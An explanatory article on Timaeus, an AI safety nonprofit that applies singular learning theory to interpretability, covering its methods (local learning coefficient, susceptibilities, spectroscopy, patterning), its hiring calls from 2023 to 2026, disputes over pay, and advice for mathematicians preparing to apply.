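# How Timaeus recruited mathematicians into developmental interpretability research

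## What Timaeus set out to do and why it wanted mathematicians

Timaeus is an AI safety nonprofit that applies singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It became public in October 2023 with *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), which described plans to seek breakthroughs in alignment "using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences".

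All four members of the core team had trained as mathematicians or physicists. Daniel Murfet, the research director, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who specialised in algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and SLT. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director, had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology startup before moving into AI safety. Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, had the same degree from Amsterdam and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was in charge of strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics.

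Timaeus started with a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, and had just hired its first research assistants. It wrote that it could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in 2024 if the research went well. It planned to work "full stack", with one group doing everything from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments.

### Singular learning theory

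The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed SLT, with students and collaborators, to cover a class of models that classical statistics handles badly. Many textbook results about learning from data assume that any change to a model's parameters changes its predictions. A straight-line fit meets that condition, because changing the slope or the intercept moves the line. Statisticians call models that don't meet it, including neural networks, singular. For example, a common type of artificial neuron passes positive inputs through and outputs zero for negative ones, so doubling the weights that lead into it and halving the weights that lead out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

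Murfet told Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that this particular symmetry is dull. The interesting fact is that different solutions to the same task have different amounts and kinds of slack, which leads Bayesian learning to favour some solutions over others.

SLT measures this slack. The loss landscape gives a network's error, or loss, for every setting of its parameters. Near a trained solution, some parameter settings have a loss that exceeds the solution's by less than a small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined it for the neighbourhood of a single trained solution, which gives the local learning coefficient, or LLC. A low LLC means the parameters can change a lot without raising the loss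 much, and in this sense the solution is simpler. Halving an already small error takes about λ more bits of precision in the parameters.

The effect appears even with one parameter, w. If the excess loss is w² and ε = 0.0001, w must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The length of this interval scales as the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, w can range from −0.1 to 0.1. This interval is ten times as long, and its length scales as the fourth root of ε, so λ is 1/4.

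With two parameters the shape starts to matter. For w₁² + w₂² the acceptable region is a small disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. This is the regular case, in which λ is simply half the number of parameters. For w₁²w₂² the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best solutions form a cross made of the two axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the region with excess loss below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.22, against 0.0003 for the disc. Here λ = 1/2. (The exact law for the cross also contains a factor of log(1/ε), which is why "roughly" belongs in the definition.)

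Simple counting fails at the centre of the cross because all the second derivatives vanish there. The usual test would find no directions that matter, although moving both parameters at once raises the loss. Real networks have far worse crossings in millions of dimensions. Algebraic geometry provides a general way to handle them. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable changes of coordinates can simplify such singularities, and Watanabe used the theorem to rewrite the excess loss as a product of powers of single coordinates, which makes λ easy to calculate. If a coordinate u appears in the product as u^(2k), and the change of coordinates stretches volume by u^h, that coordinate contributes (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest contribution.

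To check this on the disc, put w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the volume factor is u, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. The same calculation is harder for a working neural network. Mathematicians have exact values of λ for only a few families of models. Lau and colleagues relied on a recent result for one of them, deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

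### From a theorem to a measurement

The link between λ and learning runs through a quantity called the free energy. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. After n examples, the free energy of the region around a solution with average loss L is approximately

nL + λ log n

and the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, a simple but less accurate solution can win on little data and lose on more. Probability then moves from one region to the other, and this is what SLT researchers mean by a Bayesian phase transition.

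*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a small network that must compress six features into two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.06874. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon's λ is higher by 3/2 because it constrains three more parameters. With these values, the formula predicts that the hexagon overtakes the pentagon at around 450 examples, though with so small a sample, the terms the formula omits could change that number considerably.

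For larger networks nobody can derive λ, so Lau and colleagues estimate it. Their estimator is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled parameters − loss at the solution), with β = 1/log n.

The samples are random parameter settings near the solution, drawn so that a setting becomes exponentially less likely as its loss rises. If the loss barely rises when the parameters move away from the solution, the bracket is small, and so is the estimate. The scaling follows from the volume law, because if volume grows as ε^λ and probability falls off as exp(−nβε), the average of nβε is exactly λ.

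Suppose a network has seen n = 10,000 examples and the sampled settings' average loss is 0.05 higher than the solution's. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.21, so nβ is about 1,086, and multiplying by 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54. The solution is then about as complex as a regular model with 108 parameters, regardless of how many weights the network has.

It takes a geometer to explain why that 54 means anything. Theorems establish that λ exists, how it enters the free energy, and its exact value in the few solvable cases, but some steps are still unproven. For instance, Lau and colleagues keep the samples close to the solution by pulling them back towards it, and they only conjecture that the resulting quantity still equals the LLC under suitable conditions.

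Drawing the samples is a problem for a statistician. Standard Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods for sampling from complicated distributions require far too much computation because they use the whole dataset at every step. Lau and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. Researchers have to choose the step size, the strength of the pull and the number of early samples to discard, and a bad choice can produce a plausible but wrong estimate. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates matched the known values. For an ordinary image classifier, there was no known value to compare with, so the estimates were useful only for comparing similar models.

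Then somebody has to program all this and run it on networks of a useful size. The work of later years reached [language models](https://example.com) of 6.9 billion parameters

 and a reward model of 9 billion, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). The division of labour lasted too: in its call of April 2026, Timaeus (2026) sought a theorist, a computational statistician and an experimentalist as distinct kinds of research scientist.

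### Phase transitions, spectroscopy and patterning

Developmental interpretability, the programme Timaeus began with, studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Its founding hypothesis was that phase transitions organise learning, so that a network acquires its important internal structures in distinct shifts. If so, researchers who can detect, locate and understand those shifts might catch a dangerous capability or value while it forms. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden presented LLC estimation as the first generation of methods for doing so.

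The founders acknowledged at the outset that nobody knew how common such transitions were. There was also a theoretical gap, because SLT's theorems concern Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Murfet told Filan that applying SLT's predictions to networks trained this way was not yet rigorous and needed to be tested.

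Murfet also had a reason to expect the geometry to matter for alignment. Developers align models largely by engineering their training data. Some patterns in that data, such as arithmetic, explain a great deal and may become deeply embedded in a network, while the good behaviour added by safety training may be shallower and fail first when conditions change. Telling the two apart would require an account of how patterns in data become structure in a model. Murfet called this a motivating story that did not yet have much support.

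The later work took up that link between data and structure directly. Hoogland explained to Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that developmental interpretability follows the geometry around a model through training, but that one can also hold the model fixed and ask how the geometry changes with the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned this into a measurement, the susceptibility. Replace a small share h of the data with something else, legal text for example. The susceptibility is the rate at which some chosen property φ of the model, averaged over the sampled parameters, responds as h moves away from zero. Up to a scaling factor it equals

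χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the difference between the loss on the new data and the loss on the old. The covariance comes from samples around the existing model, so nobody has to retrain anything. Baker and colleagues took φ to be the excess loss when only one component's weights vary, typically those of an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in a text.

Spectroscopy uses these responses to find internal structure. Chemists shine light on a molecule and infer its bonds from the frequencies it absorbs. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used small changes in the data instead of light. They took 780,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in context, computed the response of every attention head in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and grouped tokens that produced similar responses. They found 510 interpretable clusters,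 including sentence openers, exponents in formulas and opening brackets in functions. Half the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a rival technique, had found in a larger Pythia model. This is decent evidence that the clusters are real, though it remains unclear what the other half are.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the relation dμ = χ dh, where dh is a change in the data and dμ is the resulting change in the measured properties. They then work backwards, applying a generalised inverse of χ to a desired dμ to find the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce it. In a model with 3 million parameters, they used this method to target the induction circuit, a pair of attention layers that work together to continue repeated sequences. Removing the weight on the relevant tokens almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and doubling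 or quadrupling the weight made it form sooner.

In their harder test, networks learned to classify strings of brackets from examples that fitted two rules equally well, one requiring proper nesting and the other only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Adding strings that were almost properly nested raised the LLC of the nesting solution, and all 100 retrained networks then learned the counting rule. A second set of strings, meant to favour nesting, also had the intended effect. Wang and Murfet had expected it to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered that of the nesting solution instead, so the theory properly explained only the first result.

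In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) later applied patterning to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers, to weaken its preference for long and heavily formatted text. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the wrong answer had more of this style. It fell by about as much on pairs where the right answer did, as they had intended, and overall accuracy held steady.

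### The case for recruiting scientists

The founders wanted the programme to grow faster than it could through Murfet's own students. In the announcement, van Wingerden and colleagues argued that AI safety lacked senior researchers and mentors. The young people already in the field would grow into those roles, but the founders thought the problem was too large and urgent to wait for them, so they proposed recruiting established scientists from universities.

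The founders planned to use SLT to bring mathematicians and physicists into alignment through concrete projects that drew on their existing expertise. A geometer can work on learning coefficients, for example, and a statistical physicist on phase transitions. The founders' collaborators at launch already included a statistician, a mathematical physicist, a neuroscientist and five doctoral students at Melbourne. The introductory series *distilling singular learning theory* attributed the AI community's neglect of SLT partly to its highly technical algebraic geometry, but the same geometry could attract mathematicians.

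Murfet's own path shows how this might go. Gietelink Oldenziel emailed to ask what SLT had to do with alignment, got no answer, and wrote again. Murfet told Filan that the exchange connected two beliefs Murfet had held separately, that controlling AI was a serious problem and that AI was going to work. It also weakened a reason for doing mathematics. Murfet had thought of research as adding a brick to a wall that might otherwise not be laid for decades, a view that is hard to sustain if machines will soon lay the same brick for a few cents. But Murfet had already begun to study learning machines before the emails came, so they don't fully explain the move from pure mathematics.

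Scientists who learn how neural networks work may help to build more powerful ones, and the founders raised this concern about both their research and their outreach. On outreach, they replied that scientists were starting to think about AI risk anyway as the risks became more visible, but that Timaeus could influence when they began to contribute and what they worked on.

That answer is fair for people who were coming anyway, but weaker for anyone who would have stayed in algebraic geometry if Timaeus had not recruited them. It also does not guarantee that recruits will stay with safety work. The founders had less of an answer about the research itself. They were taking advice from others in alignment, and promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk in place by the end of their first research sprint.

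*Correction for the editor: the words "language models" in the paragraph on programming carry a stray placeholder link, which should be removed.*

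## What the hiring calls asked for, 2023 to 2026

The founders wanted to bring established scientists into alignment, but they began by advertising mostly for programmers. Timaeus ran six calls for research staff between September 2023 and April 2026. Mathematical ability was optional at first, but by the last call there was a separate job for it. None of the six calls required in-depth knowledge of SLT.

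| Deadline | Roles | Mathematics | Programming | SLT | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | One to four research assistants | No stated requirement, though theorists could apply | Software development and machine learning | A plus | $17.50 an hour |
| 31 July 2024 | Two research assistants | No stated requirement | Strong Python, and machine learning engineering at the level of the ARENA course | A plus | From $35 an hour |
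| 13 February 2025 | One research lead, two research scientists, one research engineer | Strong background for scientists | Experiments in PyTorch or JAX for scientists, strong software engineering for the engineer | Some familiarity with the team's research, but not in-depth SLT | $70,000–140,000 a year |
| 14 September 2025 | One research engineer | Nothing beyond a technical degree | Strong software engineering | As in February 2025 | $70,000–140,000 a year |
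| 24 January 2026 | Research scientists and research engineers | Strong background and a research record for scientists | Experiments in PyTorch for scientists, strong software engineering for engineers | As in February 2025 | $50–100 an hour |
| 30 April 2026 | Three research scientists, one research engineer, possibly a research lead | Strong background for all scientists, and theorem-proving for theorists | A plus for theorists, necessary for everyone else | As in February 2025 | $80,000–200,000 a year |

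(PyTorch and JAX are software libraries for building and training neural networks.)

### Engineers before theorists

The first call, *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023), closed the month before Timaeus was announced. It offered six months of work on a project to test whether developmental interpretability was viable. The principal researchers were Murfet, Hoogland and Susan Wei, a statistician at the University of Melbourne. They were looking mainly for engineers, and tended to prefer skilled experimentalists who knew no singular learning theory (SLT) to less experienced programmers who knew some. They also urged talented theorists to apply.

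Under that preference, a strong programmer ranks above a weaker one who has read some Watanabe, but it's unclear from this how a strong mathematician who barely programs would have done. The list of projects gives a better indication. Six were experimental, such as improving the LLC estimates and looking for phase transitions in vision models and small language models. The three theoretical projects were to study deep linear networks, to develop "geometry probes" that would extract structural information from a transition once it was found, and to look for geometric models of computation to replace the usual ones, such as Turing machines. An algebraic geometer could have been useful on any of these three, but the team's stated focus was applied work.

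This was probably because Murfet, Wei and the Melbourne graduate students could already supply the theory, while the team had too few people to test its founding hypothesis on real networks.

Other alignment groups were hiring mathematicians to do mathematics. In 2022, Kosoy's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* required a record of proving non-trivial original theorems and did not ask for any programming. In the summer of 2023, the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* invited people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. ARC's research had run into concrete mathematical problems, including purely mathematical ones on topics such as matrix completion. A mathematician who wanted to enter alignment in 2023 without learning to train networks therefore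 had more obvious options than Timaeus.

In July 2024 Timaeus moved further towards engineering, and its hiring call no longer invited theorists. One of the two planned projects would scale LLC estimation to language models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. The other would use a refined LLC to measure how easily someone could undo a model's safety training. The new assistants would run experiments in a team of two to four, and they needed machine learning skills equivalent to those taught at ARENA, a London bootcamp for people who want to do technical AI safety work. A reader who asked which other courses would count was told that the skills mattered, not the particular courses.

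Mathematicians can meet the ARENA standard more easily in mathematics than in programming. The 2026 ARENA course lasts four to five weeks. Participants build and train their own version of GPT-2, an early language model, then study reinforcement learning and model evaluations and do a week-long research project. Applicants need some linear algebra, calculus and probability, which any mathematics graduate has. They are also expected to code well in Python, which many pure mathematicians can't do.

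### Mathematics becomes a requirement

By February 2025 Timaeus was hiring research scientists, and it now required a "strong mathematical background" along with research experience and a deep understanding of machine learning fundamentals. Formally, a bachelor's degree was enough. The first duty listed for the scientists was still to run experiments, on systems ranging from toy models with hundreds of parameters to models with billions.

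In 2023 and 2024, Timaeus treated knowledge of SLT as a plus. From 2025, it expected all applicants to have some familiarity with its research and agenda, but still didn't require in-depth knowledge of SLT. A few weeks of reading would probably have been enough to meet the new standard.

The September 2025 call, for a single engineer, interrupts the trend (Timaeus, 2025). The engineer would maintain research infrastructure and scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. Timaeus accepted a degree in mathematics, physics or computer science and set no separate mathematical requirement.

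Timaeus's January 2026 call required scientists to have a graduate degree or its equivalent and a history of research or publication. The posts were contracts tied to grants, lasting six months to a year, with no promise of longer employment. The call listed spectroscopy and patterning as research areas but dropped "theoretical foundations", which both 2025 calls had included. Timaeus was asking for more mathematical training while the work it advertised was becoming more applied.

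### Three kinds of scientist

In April 2026 Timaeus resumed recruiting for theory, with a separate post. It described three profiles for research scientists but said many of the best candidates would probably not fit neatly into one.

The experimentalist would scale susceptibility methods towards the largest models, or work on how to elicit what models can do and how models learn from examples in their input. They needed enough theory to follow the research direction, but would contribute mainly by running experiments quickly. The requirements included strong PyTorch skills, experience of training across many processors, and comfort with models of more than 10 billion parameters.

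The computational statistician would improve the sampling methods that both spectroscopy and patterning depend on. Timaeus wanted deep expertise in high-dimensional MCMC and experience with SGLD or related methods. The statistician would have to recognise when a sampler had failed to converge, design better samplers, and test them in PyTorch on models ranging from toy models to large language models.

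For the theorist role, Timaeus primarily wanted "mathematical maturity". It asked for a graduate degree, preferably a PhD, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. As examples, it gave the fields its existing staff came from: algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimisation theory and learning theory. Theorists had to be comfortable proving theorems and writing rigorous mathematics. They also had to connect formal results to empirical predictions, such as the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon in the toy model of superposition.

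Theorists had plenty of open foundational problems to work on, including extending SLT to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and relating it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs.

Programming experience was only a plus for theorists. The most valuable kind was experience with Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line, and with autoformalisation, the use of software to translate ordinary mathematics into such a language. All three profiles, including the one for theorists, required a deep understanding of the fundamentals of machine learning. Someone could acquire that from textbooks and papers without having built much, but a mathematician who had never looked at a neural network would not qualify.

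### How an algebraic geometer would have fared

A hypothetical mathematician has a PhD in algebraic geometry and a few published papers, and has read a good textbook on deep learning and a little about the Timaeus agenda. This person has written short Python scripts but has never trained a network of any size.

In September 2023 the geometer's application would have been unlikely to succeed, because the geometer lacked the skills the team mainly wanted. The geometer would have had to rely on the invitation to theorists, preferably by making a case for one of the three theoretical projects. In July 2024 there was no such invitation, and the application would have depended on whether the geometer met the ARENA requirement.

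The geometer's chances are hardest to judge for February 2025. The geometer easily meets the requirements for a degree, mathematics and research experience, but knowledge from the textbook may or may not count as a deep understanding of machine learning. Because the job is running experiments, a physicist with weaker mathematics and two years of PyTorch would have been a safer choice. Publications in mathematics were an advantage for the research lead's post, but it also required a record of leading technical projects and a deep understanding of both machine learning and alignment. The geometer would not have qualified for that post or for the engineer's post that September.

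In January 2026, Timaeus asked for a graduate degree and a research history, so a geometer's doctorate and papers would have counted for more than before. But the daily work was still experimental, so the job would have suited the geometer no better.

The April 2026 call is the first to suit geometers well. It lists algebraic geometry first among its example backgrounds, and weak programming no longer disqualifies anyone. Applicants still have to show a real grasp of machine learning and some ability to get from a theorem to a prediction. Learning SLT in the intervening years would have given a geometer an advantage in every round, but in the early rounds, spending the same time on PyTorch would probably have helped more.

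### The argument over pay

Pay rose along with the requirements. Assistants in 2023 were offered $17.50 an hour as contractors, or $35,000 for a full year. In 2024 the rate was $35 an hour, or about $70,000 a year at full-time hours, which is where the 2025 salary scale began. The hourly rates of January 2026 were based on a scale of $80,000 to $160,000, with about 30% added because contractors got no benefits. The maximum in April was still $160,000 before a 25% bonus for working from one of the hubs in Berkeley, London or Melbourne, which raised it to $200,000.

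The pay in the first offer drew complaints in the comments on the *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability*. One reader said they would have applied at about $50 an hour, given the cost of living in Berkeley. They wrote that the actual rate was about three-quarters below Google's minimum for machine learning engineers and less than graduate students typically earned.

The comparison with students is accurate, at least for Berkeley. According to the University of California's *UC reaches tentative agreements with the UAW mediated by Mayor Steinberg*, minimum pay for half-time teaching assistants there was to reach $36,500 by October 2024. A full-time research assistant at Timaeus would have earned slightly less, although that rate is later than the one students had in 2023, and doctoral students also work outside their teaching hours. The offer was also below Berkeley's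 legal minimum for employees, which the City of Berkeley's *Berkeley Minimum Wage* notice put at $18.07 an hour from July 2023, but that law covers people employed in the city, and these were remote contracts.

Hoogland replied that the right comparison was academia, where $35,000 was, unfortunately, normal for research assistants and doctoral students. Hoogland expected most of the hires to come from outside the United States, where wages were often two to four times lower. A reader in Chiang Mai agreed that the money would go a long way in Thailand. The assistants would also get mentorship and training, exceptional candidates could get more money, and the founders were paying themselves even less. Hoogland thought enough strong people would accept the pay cut because research positions were so scarce, and added that one had to be "somewhat crazy" to want to do research anyway.

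A doctoral student on about $40,000 a year did not accept the comparison. The student put up with low pay largely because a doctorate is a credential that employers recognise worldwide, backed by the names of a university and a supervisor. Timaeus could offer neither the credential nor the backing, so the student thought its offer combined the worst of academia and industry.

This objection is stronger, and mentorship doesn't answer it. The team said the work could lead to conference publications, recommendations and perhaps a permanent job, but in 2023 nobody could know what a recommendation from an organisation without a public name would be worth. The objection is weaker for someone who already had a doctorate. For that person the problem was the pay, especially when the Alignment Research Center was offering most of its theorists between $150,000 and $400,000 that same summer.

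Another commenter suggested hiring fewer people and paying them more. The budget was $70,000 for one to four assistants over half a year, just enough to pay four full-time assistants $17.50 an hour or two $35 an hour. In 2024, Timaeus advertised for two assistants at $35 an hour.

### Supervising AI research assistants

Familiarity with language models was already "a major plus" for the research assistants of 2024. By April 2026 AI assistants at Timaeus were doing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code. Producing the work had stopped being the main bottleneck, and checking and directing it had taken its place. Timaeus therefore put "a premium" on people who could supervise AI assistants well. (The premium was an advantage in selection, and did not add to the salary.)

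Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students. A supervisor has to judge quickly whether somebody else's work is any good, find the places where a mistake would do most damage, and break a problem into parts that can be checked. Mathematics professors do this regularly when they check their students' proofs. Timaeus wrote that applicants would stand out if they had supervised graduate students, managed research, or shown skill in working with AI assistants. The last of these gave new PhDs with no students of their own another way to stand out.

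This turned experience that had counted for little in the earlier rounds into an asset for academics. It may also help explain why theorists no longer had to program, since a mathematician's poor Python matters less when an assistant writes the code. The interest in Lean is also consistent with this. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, the computer checks every step, so the supervisor can concentrate on whether the formal statement is the one they meant to prove and whether it is relevant to real networks.

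The skill transfers less well to experiments. A geometer who has experience supervising but has never run a sampler may not notice when an AI assistant has tuned one badly, which is a good reason to keep the machine learning requirement for theorists. Resolution, the larger alignment nonprofit that the leaders of Timaeus helped found in June 2026, also plans to screen AI-generated research with both theory and experiment, because each can expose false progress that the other misses.

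## How applicants were selected and how to prepare

In July 2024, Timaeus asked applicants for a résumé, a brief statement of interest and answers to a few questions. It then invited promising applicants to two 30-minute interviews, one about their background and one in research coding. Candidates could use language models and any other resources in the coding interview because Timaeus wanted it to resemble real work.

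From 2025, the main hurdle was a work test. In the February round, Timaeus paid candidates to complete one or two four-hour assessments that simulated the job. Candidates then had a 30-minute call with Hoogland and van Wingerden, a 45-minute technical interview with team members, and sometimes one more interview. References came last, and Timaeus told applicants that good ones could make a notable difference.

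Timaeus trimmed this process slightly in the next two rounds. In September 2025 it set a single assessment. In January 2026 it put only one of the two directors on the call, cut the technical interview to 30 minutes, and allowed for combining the call with the interview.

In April 2026, Timaeus newly asked applicants to describe one project that showed why they suited a particular role. It also moved the call ahead of the tests. Applicants then took an optional but encouraged coding assessment, followed by the paid work test, an interview and references. The first offers were due by late May. Strong candidates from earlier rounds, including people who had applied through MATS, a mentored research programme in AI safety, could skip parts of the process.

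A work test helps people whose CVs understate their skills. A mathematician who had taught themselves PyTorch could prove it in four hours, even without a machine learning job or degree. The project description lets applicants choose their own evidence, and Timaeus did not say that the project had to involve machine learning.

### What went wrong in 2023

Timaeus published applicant figures only for its first round. The *Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* drew 70 responses, and the team invited 10 applicants to interview. In October, van Wingerden and colleagues named the first two assistants hired, Sai Niranjan and George Wang. They made up about 3% of applicants, and since the budget allowed for four assistants at most, the final rate can't have been much above 6%. These figures are a poor guide to the later rounds, which offered better pay and different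 jobs.

After the deadline, Hoogland posted feedback for all applicants. The main advice was to have more legible projects, meaning work a stranger can find and judge quickly. More than half the applicants could have helped themselves just by making a personal website or tidying their profile on GitHub, where programmers publish code. The reviewers had little time for each application and did not want to search through old coursework for the one project that mattered.

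The team also rejected a fair number of decent candidates outright because they wanted part-time work, although the call had encouraged talented people to apply even if they were only available part-time. The 2024 call required full-time availability.

Some applications were careless, with poor punctuation, an overly casual tone or unanswered questions, and Hoogland considered a bad application worse than none. Quite a few other applicants came from data science, and Hoogland warned them that using machine learning is quite different from researching it. They could show they were suited to research by doing a project in interpretability or a related area. Pure mathematicians usually have years of research experience but none in machine learning, and the same sort of project would help them gain some.

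Wang's own application fits this advice. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* (Wang, 2024) describes Wang's doctorate in combinatorics and a couple of subsequent years as a software engineer at startups. Wang had no public code, because the earlier work belonged to employers, but had a personal website and later learned that one of its blog posts had been fairly influential in the hiring decision. So at least one of the first two assistants was a mathematician, though one who could already program professionally.

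Hoogland admitted that the team had almost certainly made mistakes. Wang says that technical hiring tests generally err towards rejection, because hiring the wrong person usually harms an employer much more than turning away a good one. Being turned down once was therefore weak evidence that someone was unsuitable.

### Ways in besides a job

Timaeus and its collaborators offered several other routes, all of which date from before the founding of Resolution in June 2026.

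Murfet and Hoogland's MATS stream, on applications of SLT to AI safety, suits people who have some research experience and want supervision in a new field. MATS lists separate expectations for empirical and theoretical fellows. Empirical fellows need machine learning engineering skills at the level of ARENA, the London bootcamp, and research experience in any field. Theoretical fellows need research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. In both cases, the mentors look for publications as evidence by default. They don't expect applicants to know SLT, but they ask those who pass the first round to do some background reading.

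A mathematician with a few published papers and no programming experience could formally apply as a theoretical fellow, at a time when most jobs at Timaeus were out of reach. In practice, the fellowship may differ less from those jobs than this suggests, because the mentors want people who are willing to run experiments, and most projects combine theory with measurement. One purely theoretical example they give is proving that the sampling methods converge. Fellows usually join a team of two to four others that meets both mentors every week, and each fellow also meets one mentor alone every other week.

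Hoogland entered the field through MATS, as one of 58 fellows in the winter 2022–23 cohort. In a testimonial for the programme, Hoogland calls it a turning point and the best opportunity for people early in their careers. Hoogland now mentors there, which may bias the praise, but the programme did lead Hoogland to help organise the first SLT conferences, and developmental interpretability grew out of those.

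The Research Fellows Program is for tenured faculty and senior researchers who want to keep their academic posts. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Fellows Program* listing describes fellows as leading their own research in learning theory and alignment, supervising projects and contributing to joint publications. They get computing resources and travel support, and their pay depends on experience and the time they commit. This route comes closest to the founders' original plan to involve established scientists, and it solves the part-time problem for anyone senior enough. Timaeus reported in February 2024 that its bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects, but it did not announce the programme until April 2026.

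People who weren't ready to apply could join the developmental interpretability community's Discord server or follow the weekly SLT seminar on metauni, held in the online game platform Roblox. The conferences began in Berkeley in the summer of 2023. That autumn there was a four-day workshop in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a week-long conference in Oxford, followed by two days on long-term open problems for senior researchers. Later events were broader. Timaeus' *Latest News* lists ILIAD in August 2024 and ODYSSEY in August 2025. Timaeus described ODYSSEY as a five-day conference in Berkeley for theoretical alignment researchers.

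The event best suited to a working mathematician was probably a six-week focus period at the University of Sydney in November and December 2025. Murfet and Wei organised it with Geordie Williamson, a Sydney mathematician. Two years after Timaeus set out to provide an entry point for mathematicians, they wrote in the announcement that many want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject".

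In 2023 the founders planned a university course that might have helped applicants prepare. They intended to pilot "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, and it was to be modelled on the mathematical methods courses that physics students take. It probably never ran. Timaeus did not mention it in its review of 2024 or in its news up to January 2026, which covers even individual seminar talks. Murfet, an obvious person to teach it, left the university in early 2025. The Fields Academy in Toronto now has a comparable graduate course, *Mathematics for AI Safety*. Its 12 weeks include formal verification, decision theory and how weaker evaluators can supervise stronger AI systems, and students finish by presenting projects.

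### Preparing from a mathematics background

Timaeus's reading list, *Learn about SLT*, has a theoretical path for people with a background in mathematics or physics and an applied path for people who know machine learning. A mathematician who has never trained a network can start the theoretical path immediately, but it includes no programming, and the applied path requires machine learning knowledge they don't have. The sensible order is to take the theoretical path, learn to train networks, and then take the applied path.

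The reading on theory starts with Liam Carroll's series *distilling singular learning theory*. The pen-and-paper exercises in *Singular learning theory* (Furman, 2024) come next. Zach Furman wrote them after finding worked examples easier to learn from than the theorems in full generality, and Timaeus tells serious readers not to skip them. Watanabe's 2009 monograph is a less suitable starting point, even for an algebraic geometer, because it spends four chapters on rapid background before reaching the main proofs in chapter 6. His 2018 textbook has more exercises and assumes some of the hardest results.

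This step would show a reviewer that the applicant is familiar with the research, as Timaeus has expected since 2025, especially if the applicant posts some worked solutions. Mathematicians have an advantage here. In *My trip to NeurIPS 2025*, a new Timaeus employee describes meeting several people at the machine learning conference who had read the online material and decided it was too hard for them.

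The next thing to prepare is engineering. The reading list recommends ARENA to people who want to learn more machine learning. Reaching the level of that course would show a reviewer that the applicant could join an experiment without needing PyTorch lessons first. Wang thinks people generally overestimate how much engineering they need, and that three to six months of study alone is often inefficient, but makes an exception for people who can't program. A mathematician in that position should learn enough to train a small network and find their own bugs, then start a project and learn the rest as needed. Someone applying only for theoretical work can learn less engineering than this.

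The last step is a small public project. Timaeus recommends first working through some of the starter notebooks that come with devinterp, its software package for estimating the LLC. A good project after that is to estimate the LLC of a toy model for which the true value is known, so that any error is visible.

Even the two-parameter examples are instructive. Suppose n = 10,000, so that nβ is about 1,086, and a perfect sampler draws parameters from the square between −1 and 1, with no pull towards the solution. For w₁² + w₂² it would return 1, which is the true λ. For the cross, w₁²w₂², the true λ is 1/2, but the same sampler would return about 0.39. The sampler is not at fault. The cause is the extra factor of log(1/ε) in the volume law for the cross, which makes the expected estimate approximately

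1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96)

This approaches 1/2 so slowly that a million examples would raise it only to 0.42. A beginner who expected 0.5 might adjust the step size until it appeared, replacing a correct measurement with a wrong one. An applicant who reported 0.39, derived the correction and showed that the sampler had converged would give a reviewer good evidence that they can connect a theorem to an experiment. Code written by an AI assistant can't demonstrate that ability for them.

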